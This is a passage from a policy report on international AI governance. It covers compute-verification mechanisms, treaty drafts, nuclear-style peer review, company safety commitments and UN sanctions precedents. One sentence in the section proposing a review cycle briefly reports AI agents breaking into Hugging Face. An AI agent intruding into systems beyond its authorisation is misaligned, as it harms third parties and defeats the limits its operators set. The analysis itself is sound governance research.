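Developers can also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Six such data centres would be enough for the run in the estimate. Each would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

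Inspectors learn little about existing models by counting chips. A thief who copies a model's weights needs storage space but no training run. The owner of a lawful model can give it more computing power while it runs, connect it to dangerous tools or use thousands of copies against a target. To control such use, inspectors would have to know where every copy runs. Scher and Thiergart consider it more promising to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and monitor that building closely, but this cannot work for weights that a developer has already published.

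### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Many AI researchers look to nuclear history for guidance, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology that develops quickly, that private companies do much of the research, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about AI's risks. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also thinks the analogy helps people describe rivalry between states and take ambitious proposals seriously.

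The case for studying the IAEA is stronger than the case for copying it. The agency mainly inspects states that have no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need access to the leading AI powers, the United States and China. The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Under the New START treaty, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, and they never resumed. Those inspectors counted missiles and warheads, but AI inspectors would have to know what a chip was doing, because the same chip can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model.

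In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could likewise reject a limit on AI training as unfair if it took effect while American models were ahead.

### Mechanisms and how ready they are

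Two reports describe how a government could check what a rival's chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart's report was first dated November 2024 and released more widely in June 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months and sets out six largely independent "layers" of verification.

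| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own work for confidential analysis | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether declared jobs add up to the site's total activity | The analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
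| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected violations | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Several of these methods contribute to what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which resembles the accounts of a plutonium plant. A data centre records every job its chips have done, and inspectors check a sample, for instance by running some jobs again elsewhere and comparing the results. The operator then has to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days in 100 days, and inspectors would have to account for about 71% of those chip-days to rule out a run of $10^{26}$ operations. For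 a run of $10^{24}$ they would have to account for 99.7%, which would be very difficult if the operator were trying to deceive them.

Rerunning jobs is also difficult in practice because it requires a data centre that both governments trust with their companies' secrets. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow link could carry text to users but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip, in a case that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

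*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The records would be raw evidence for checking what the operator declared, but the method does not cover undeclared chips.

Most of this technology is immature. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their mechanisms need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers make substantial progress, but that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that ordinary inspection is also available now, but is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can make up for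 missing technology by granting more access. However, governments are least likely to grant the access needed today, which would put foreign inspectors inside the most valuable data centres.

### Two treaty drafts

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which development may continue unless the risks prove unacceptable. Government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and revise it. Public evaluators would test models above the threshold during development, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors could make routine or challenge visits. The rules would ideally also cover military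 models.

This design is flexible, but it relies heavily on the institutes' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. An institute might also hesitate to stop its own country's leading company on disputed evidence, especially if a rival country's institute had just allowed a similar model.

A proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, leaves much less to judgement. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025,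 took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train, so training a new model with that much computation would be illegal, although people could keep using existing ones. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the rate used in the estimate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations and 18 days to reach $10^{22}$. The rule is therefore a reasonable guard against the banned runs, but it would put many university computers under inspection.

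*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns similar ideas into treaty articles. Parties would have 120 days to gather their large chip clusters in declared facilities and register them with a new international agency. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The agency would verify chip use continuously on site, and operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use it could not verify. The agency's director could lower the training limits immediately to keep up with better algorithms, subject to the council's approval after 30 days.

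The same draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party, with access within 24 hours. Access would be much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspections would be harder to start, because a majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve each one. Both the accused and the accusing state would have to accept the inspectors. Since no state has used the convention's easier procedure, an AI agency should probably expect to rely on its permanent presence at declared sites. A serious breach would lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, force. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

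### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to MIRI's agreement is that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign it. Scher and colleagues accept that this was true in 2025, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Many experts reject such estimates, and the US government told the Security Council in September 2026 that it saw no reason for a pause. The drafters also admit that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. In the meantime, they suggest building up in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

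Others would prefer to wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that a late halt would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. There would also be more chips by then, spread among more owners. These are good reasons to start counting chips early, but they are not enough to determine where a ban should begin.

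Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. They argue that algorithms would otherwise improve until ordinary home computers became dangerous, and no government could acceptably monitor those. They think a ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these researchers, and the draft on the book's website would also allow the agency to monitor their employment and whereabouts. The research ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because two people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, without any equipment for inspectors to count.

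Governments could abuse the new powers that such monitoring would give them. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. They propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will mainly persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, because everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

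The agreement also leaves the chips in place, so a government that seized a monitored site with 100,000 of them could pass the $10^{24}$ limit in about seven hours, long before other states had agreed on a response. Destroying the chips would give much more warning, but it would also end the permitted uses that make the agreement acceptable. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. A larger margin between the limit and the dangerous level would help, though nobody knows where that level is.

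Governments could try out some of these methods without limiting AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using American export controls as a testing ground, and rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established. Beijing may distrust any method it first encountered through those controls. A UN-hosted register of data centres above 10 MW would be more neutral. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 such sites worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Other states could check many entries by satellite without anyone's permission. The register would miss small and well-hidden sites, but it would give inspectors a baseline if governments later agreed on a limit.

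## Peer review and public exposure

In peer review, each government reports on its own conduct, and other governments read the report, ask questions and recommend improvements. This is much less intrusive than inspection, which requires access that few governments would grant to their most valuable data centres. Peer review gives nobody the right to enter a building, and a bad result carries no penalty. Governments improve because they learn something, or because they dislike looking bad in front of other states or their own public.

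### A nuclear safety review, step by step

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its parties have general duties, such as maintaining a legal framework, a regulator, adequate money and staff, and emergency plans (IAEA, 2024). The convention has no inspectors, so the parties review each other about every three years.

The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) set the timetable. The dates below come from the *Summary Report* of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026).

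| Step | Time before the meeting | Latest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Parties form country groups | 19 months | 5 September 2024 |
| Each party files its national report | 7.5 months | 1 September 2025 |
| Other parties send written questions | 4 months | 15 December 2025 |
| The party answers in writing | 1 month | 16 March 2026 |
| The groups meet in Vienna | – | 13–24 April 2026 |

The guidelines rank countries by their number of reactors and put the largest programmes in different groups, so the biggest operators are mostly grouped with smaller ones. Any party may still question any report. The officials who chair a group and draft its findings must come from countries outside it.

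The questions can be very specific. In 2017 Spain asked Belgium when it would finish analysing fire and flooding risks at all its reactors, and whether each plant would get its own analysis. Belgium replied that the deadline had been 1 January 2016 and that the operator had submitted the studies, according to *Preguntas formuladas por España a las Partes Contratantes* (2017), a list published by the Spanish regulator, CSN.

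At the meeting, each country presents its report and answers further questions. Its group then agrees on a country review report, which lists good practices, suggestions and "challenges", meaning difficult issues or weaknesses. The country has to explain at the next meeting what it has done about them. But the group decides by consensus and includes the reviewed country, which can in principle block a finding it dislikes.

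Outsiders see little of this process because the country review reports stay in a restricted database and the public summary discusses safety problems without naming the country concerned. In 2026 the summary mentioned "one Contracting Party" that could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. This was plainly Ukraine, whose Zaporizhzhia plant Russia occupies, as the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said openly. A country may publish its own result, as Switzerland did. Its review group found four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts, according to the Swiss regulator, ENSI (2026).

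Of the 98 parties, 87 attended in 2026, 13 filed no report and 33 asked no questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less for safety than they might appear to. China was among the 11 that filed late. The parties asked 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered.

### Fukushima and the Vienna Declaration

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan had been through four of these review meetings. The convention requires countries to effectively separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, yet Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted it. Polite questions at the four meetings had not been enough to change this arrangement, which suited powerful people in Japan. The country set up an independent regulator only after the accident, in 2012.

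The parties held an extra meeting in 2012 and rewrote their guidelines to get clearer reports and more openness. In a speech in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), Rafael Grossi, then an Argentine diplomat, said that by February 2015 nearly all parties with operating plants had reassessed the plants' safety or promised to. He also said that operators and national regulators had acted without delay. The accident itself was probably the main reason for these reassessments, while the convention gave regulators a place to compare results.

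In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment requiring nuclear plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. The same objectives would have been used to identify and carry out appropriate improvements at existing plants. Those improvements were the expensive part, since more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted.

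Two-thirds of the parties voting in spring 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposal, but the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. A senior American official argued that ratifying it would distract governments from getting every party to participate fully, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, blamed politics and fear of costs. He conceded that domestic reasons would have kept too many countries from ratifying the amendment, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

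The convention allows a two-thirds vote on an amendment if consensus fails, but the parties chose not to hold one. Grossi, who chaired the conference, warned against a "two tiered" system in which some states had stricter duties than others. On 9 February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It keeps much of the Swiss aim for new plants, but existing ones need only "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, and the declaration is not legally binding.

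The declaration still had some effect on the reviews, because the parties agreed to cover its principles in their national reports. In 2026 they concluded that the reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the principles. That conclusion relies on governments' own accounts, so it is weak evidence that any old reactor is safer. But because governments agreed to report, one that has done nothing must either admit this in its report or mislead the other parties.

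### Human rights, climate and biological weapons

Other treaties and UN bodies use reviews that differ in who reads the reports and what the public sees.

| System | Cycle | Who examines the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 3 years | Officials from other parties, led by regulators | National reports, unless the country objects |
| Universal Periodic Review | 4–5 years | Diplomats from any UN member | Reports, debate and recommendations |
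| Paris Agreement | 2 years | Technical experts, then other governments | Reports and expert findings |
| Biological weapons returns | 1 year | Nobody | Returns that governments choose to release |

Since 2008, the UN Human Rights Council has examined the human rights record of every UN member through the Universal Periodic Review. Governments have accepted roughly three-quarters of the recommendations they received. UPR Info, a non-profit in Geneva, estimated in 2014 that states had at least partly carried out 48% of recommendations about halfway to their next review. Both figures probably overstate the review's influence, because a recommendation to "continue efforts" is easy to accept and carry out, and some governments would have made the changes anyway.

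The Universal Periodic Review's main achievement was that every state took part. Israel stayed away in 2013 but returned later that year, and Nicaragua went through its review in 2024 but refused to attend the adoption of the outcome, according to The Insider. Then the United States missed its review on 7 November 2025. The Human Rights Council urged it to cooperate and moved the review to November 2026, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). On 10 November 2026 the United States stayed away again, which Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls unprecedented. The State Department said it did not recognise the Council's authority. The Trump administration had accused the Council of bias against the United States and Israel, according to CBS News' *U.S. set to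 become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026).

The Council cannot hold the session without a delegation from the country under review, so a boycott stops it. Rights groups had already sent in 192 submissions, as Human Rights Watch's *Civil Society Call for Scrutiny of United States’ Rights Record* (2026) reports, so some of the preparation was still useful. Campaigners have asked the UN's human rights chief to report on the United States in early 2027 anyway. In ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a group of non-profits also urged the Council to deal with boycotts before the next cycle begins. Some UN human rights committees already follow a better rule and examine states that send no report.

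The Paris Agreement on climate change has more technical reviews. Every two years, parties report their emissions and their progress towards targets they set themselves. Experts check the reports, and other governments then ask questions. The reviews can show whether a country is keeping its promise, but the experts cannot judge whether the target is ambitious enough, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and fewer than half of the parties met the deadline, although the poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

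The Biological Weapons Convention has the weakest system of the four, and governments have had little else to rely on since its verification protocol failed. Since 1987, parties have been expected to exchange yearly returns, which now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. Only about 40% did so in the mid-2010s, and the share did not pass half until the early 2020s. Many returns are not public. The Soviet Union filed them while running its secret weapons programme. Returns that nobody examines can reassure neighbours about an honest government, but they reveal little about one that is willing to lie.

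### When review changes behaviour

In a 2019 study, the political scientist Valentina Carraro used a survey and interviews to ask people who take part in these reviews what the reviews achieve. Officials tended to credit the Universal Periodic Review with putting pressure on governments, and the UN's expert committees more with giving governments something to learn from. The diplomats who conduct the Universal Periodic Review can embarrass a government but may not know how to fix the problems they raise, such as poor prison conditions.

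Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen then compared five peer reviews in *Fears of Peers?* (2019). The design of the review and the participants' willingness to accept pressure explained differences in the amount of pressure better than the subject or the reviewers' expertise did. These studies measure what participants believe, and people who spend weeks on a review may overrate it. They still suggest that expert reviewers improve the advice but don't necessarily make governments follow it.

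Repeated reviews seem to help. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found in 2020 that states' human rights practices tended to improve as the states went through more reviews by UN committees. They also found that in Latin America, the local press covered the reviews and domestic groups used them. Campaigners can find a state's promises in the first report and use the next one to ask what happened to them.

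Public naming without such a process has a mixed record. Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 and found that governments named for abuses often improved some political rights but seldom reduced political violence, and sometimes increased it. Amanda Murdie and David Davis found in 2012 that criticism by human rights organisations worked better when those organisations were active in the country or when other outsiders joined in. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten showed in 2018 that governments in the Universal Periodic Review go easier on friendly states but are more likely to accept criticism from them.

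A case from anti-corruption policy met nearly all of these conditions. In 2006 the United Kingdom dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the British company BAE Systems, and campaigners challenged the decision in court. In 2008 the OECD's working group on bribery, whose members regularly examine each other's laws, called British law deficient and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might start to check British companies more closely. Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. The campaigners and the scandal would have created pressure anyway, but the review gave the campaigners an expert judgement that ministers could not easily dismiss as partisan.

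### What AI companies promised and did

The Paris Call is too recent to show whether AI companies keep their international promises, but two earlier efforts have a longer record. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers.

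Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and small firms that do not build frontier models. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. The answers make companies' practices easier to compare, but the OECD does not check the answers, and no government or expert panel questions the companies about them. The process has an equivalent of the nuclear convention's national report, but not of the review that follows it.

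The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own limit, much as each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement.

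By METR's count, only 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI released a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish one until August. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google denied it. The dispute was hard to settle because Google had called the first release experimental, and no one had the authority to decide whether the commitments covered it.

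The most systematic assessment covers an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Outsiders could judge little beyond what companies disclosed, so the scores measure public evidence of compliance more reliably than actual compliance. A company might have had good security and not disclosed it.

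Some evidence suggests that scoring companies changes what they disclose, at least for a while. In October 2023, a Stanford-led team gave leading developers an average of 37 out of 100 for transparency. Seven months later, after the team had asked companies to supply information, the average was 58. It fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The team had changed the criteria and the list of companies, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they show no steady improvement.

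### Whether exposure works on those who do not care

Sceptics object that exposure influences only actors who care about their reputation. The American boycott of the human rights review and the Soviet declarations on biology support this objection. A state that secretly breaks a treaty usually expects the gains to outweigh any damage to its reputation, and a government that calls the reviewers illegitimate may win votes by defying them.

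Supporters reply that a published finding also reaches people who can impose penalties of their own. The best evidence comes from pollution data in the US, where the government first published how much toxic waste individual factories released in 1989. James Hamilton found that listed companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors had learned something about future lawsuits and clean-up costs, so publication may have worked without making managers feel any shame.

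The same could happen with AI if a finding changed what investors expected a company to pay, but at present it often would not. A poor safety score costs a developer little if customers want the best model and no law makes the developer liable for harm the model causes. Investors might even reward a company for releasing a model before its more careful competitors do.

Courts can act on a finding only if the company has broken a law. California's SB 53, the law that requires developers to report critical incidents, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow that framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If peer reviewers found that a developer was ignoring its framework, the state's attorney general could have a case. But the fine is small for companies of this size,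 and the risk of a lawsuit may lead them to promise less or write more vaguely.

Exposure is even less certain to work through voters. American and British voters can punish a government for ignoring a warning, but Chinese citizens cannot vote theirs out. Exposure would still matter to Chinese developers that sell abroad, since a foreign bank or ministry might avoid a model with a bad record. But American negotiators would surely notice that exposure puts more domestic pressure on democracies.

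The reply therefore succeeds only in part. Exposure can influence companies and governments that are indifferent to shame if someone else has the information and a way to act on it. It is weak against a secret programme or a government that its own courts, press and voters cannot restrain.

### A review cycle for frontier AI

A review modelled on the nuclear convention would examine how each government supervises its developers. Each national report could cover the regulator's powers and independence, the tests the regulator has seen, recent incidents, and the safeguards around model weights. The IAEA urges governments in its guidelines to let plant operators help write the report and attend the meeting. An American delegation could bring staff from OpenAI or Google to answer questions that officials could not. Countries without developers could file a short report on how they protect users,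 which might avoid some of the gaps in the nuclear reports.

Staff from the national testing institutes would be natural reviewers, though rivals would not tell them everything. Hatz describes work by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Discussing a regulator's powers takes less trust than discussing how a developer secures its models, so the first review cycle should probably start with regulators.

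The timetable would have to change, because reports for a meeting in mid-January 2027 would have been due around 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Parties could update their reports a month before the meeting. They could also call an extra session after a serious incident, as the nuclear regulators did after Fukushima. If a government refuses to attend, the review should go ahead without it, using company disclosures, incident reports and submissions from outside groups.

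The hardest choice is how much to publish. Domestic groups cannot use findings they never see, and some participants raised concerns about limited public access to the nuclear reviews as early as 2010, according to *Nuclear Safety*, a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. But a public debate is harder for a government to accept than a technical meeting run by regulators, which names no country in its public conclusions. The United States, China and Russia all attended the nuclear review in April 2026, seven months before the United States boycotted the human rights review. The Trump administration's hostility to the Human Rights Council explains much of the difference, and American companies also have reactors to sell. An AI review could start by publishing the national reports and the non-sensitive questions and answers, while keeping the group's verdict on each country confidential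 for the first cycle. Journalists and legislators could then see which questions their government had failed to answer.

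## Sanctions and referral to the Security Council

Peer review produces recommendations that a government may ignore. Under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, a serious breach can also go to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. North Korea, Iran and Syria all had allies on the Council, and in each case a veto eventually weakened the response.

### From a finding to a penalty

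IAEA inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The board can vote by simple majority to find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also refer cases of particular gravity to the Council.

The Council can put the matter on its agenda with nine of its 15 votes, and no state can veto that step. It can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only if it first decides that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Those decisions also need nine votes, but any of the five permanent members can veto them.

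| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical finding | Inspectors | The state denies them access |
| Non-compliance and referral | Majority of the agency's board | Members delay, or prefer to negotiate |
| Place on the Council's agenda | Nine Council members | Too few votes |
| Sanctions or force | Nine Council members, with no veto | One permanent member |
| Carrying out the sanctions | Every UN member | Governments look away or reject the decision |
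| Monitoring the sanctions | A panel of experts with a temporary mandate | A veto on renewal, or a dispute over who sits on the panel |

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Council the following April. North Korea had already given notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

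The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but China and Russia opposed any penalty. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after the first North Korean nuclear test. It tightened them after later tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. By then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated that the country had about 50 warheads in early 2025.

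North Korea withstood the sanctions partly because China, its main trading partner, enforced them unevenly. North Korea also found other income. In early 2024 the UN's expert panel was investigating suspected North Korean cyberattacks that had brought in about $3 billion since 2017. That March, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The sanctions remain in force, but no UN experts investigate breaches. Eleven governments, including the United States and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, which Russia and China can more easily dismiss as partisan.

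### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges in early 2006 and about 19,000 in 2013.

In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. It is hard to say how much the UN sanctions contributed to this. American and European measures against Iranian oil and banks did more economic damage, although the UN resolutions made it easier for other countries to join in. The deal also let Iran keep enriching uranium at a low level, which the Council had originally told it to stop doing.

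The negotiators included a mechanism called snapback to get around the veto. Any participant in the deal could tell the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). A permanent member could veto that resolution but had no way to block the sanctions from returning.

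The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August. In September only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted to continue the sanctions relief, five short of the nine votes needed, as SGGP's *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt* reported. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

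Snapback formally restored the sanctions despite the veto power of Russia and China, but it could not make these two permanent members apply them. Both maintain that the sanctions never legally came back. They rejected all eight experts UN officials proposed for a monitoring panel, and the sanctions committee has no chair. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 members, to extend the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

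Eight days before that veto, the IAEA board had reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely because China and Russia had opposed the referral. On 27 October, the two countries also tried to stop the Council from meeting on the referral but lost the agenda vote by 11 to 2, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The Council met, but no new sanctions followed.

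Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The agency has been unable to check this stock since the attacks. On 13 November 2026, it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This finding reflects missing evidence and does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

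### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Years of diplomacy had not persuaded Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but this threat, along with American and Russian pressure, led it to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. By June 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

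Syria's declaration was incomplete. It listed 26 sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspects that there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Government forces later used chlorine and sarin. In September 2013 the Council had promised to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its obligations, but it needed a new vote to do so. Russia and China vetoed the sanctions in February 2017.

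The Council had also set up a body in 2015 to identify who was behind each attack. In late 2017 the body blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed three proposals to extend the body's mandate that autumn, the first two days before this finding, and the body closed.

Other governments then took the question to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2021, after its new investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty for any member. The suspension did not make the government reveal its hidden weapons, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it largely symbolic. That changed only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in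 December 2024 and the new government let inspectors into undeclared sites. Syria regained its vote on 9 July 2026. The OPCW's investigators had at least established who was responsible for the attacks, which the Council could not do after 2017.

### How often UN sanctions work

The most detailed measurement comes from *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. Targeted sanctions hit particular people, companies or goods instead of a whole economy. The research team divided 23 UN sanctions regimes between 1991 and 2013 into 63 episodes, each a period in which the sanctions and their aims stayed roughly the same. They then judged three possible effects separately:

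- **Coercing** means getting the target to change its behaviour. It worked about 10% of the time.
- **Constraining** means making the forbidden activity harder, for instance by cutting off money or parts. It worked a little over a quarter of the time.
- **Signalling** means marking the target as having violated an international norm. It also worked a little over a quarter of the time.

Sanctions counted as effective only if the outcome was largely successful and they contributed noticeably to it. Their contribution is difficult to judge because governments usually add their own sanctions, negotiate or use force at the same time as the UN sanctions. Researchers can disagree widely about this. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes claimed by an earlier study of sanctions and accepted only five.

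The data also leave out cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that targets that expect to give in often do so when threatened, which leaves the more stubborn ones to be sanctioned. The 63 episodes are also not independent, because a long sanctions regime supplies several of them. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between coercion and constraint is large enough to matter for AI. If a government imports all its chips, sanctions may slow its AI development much more easily than they change its policy.

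### The veto and frontier developers

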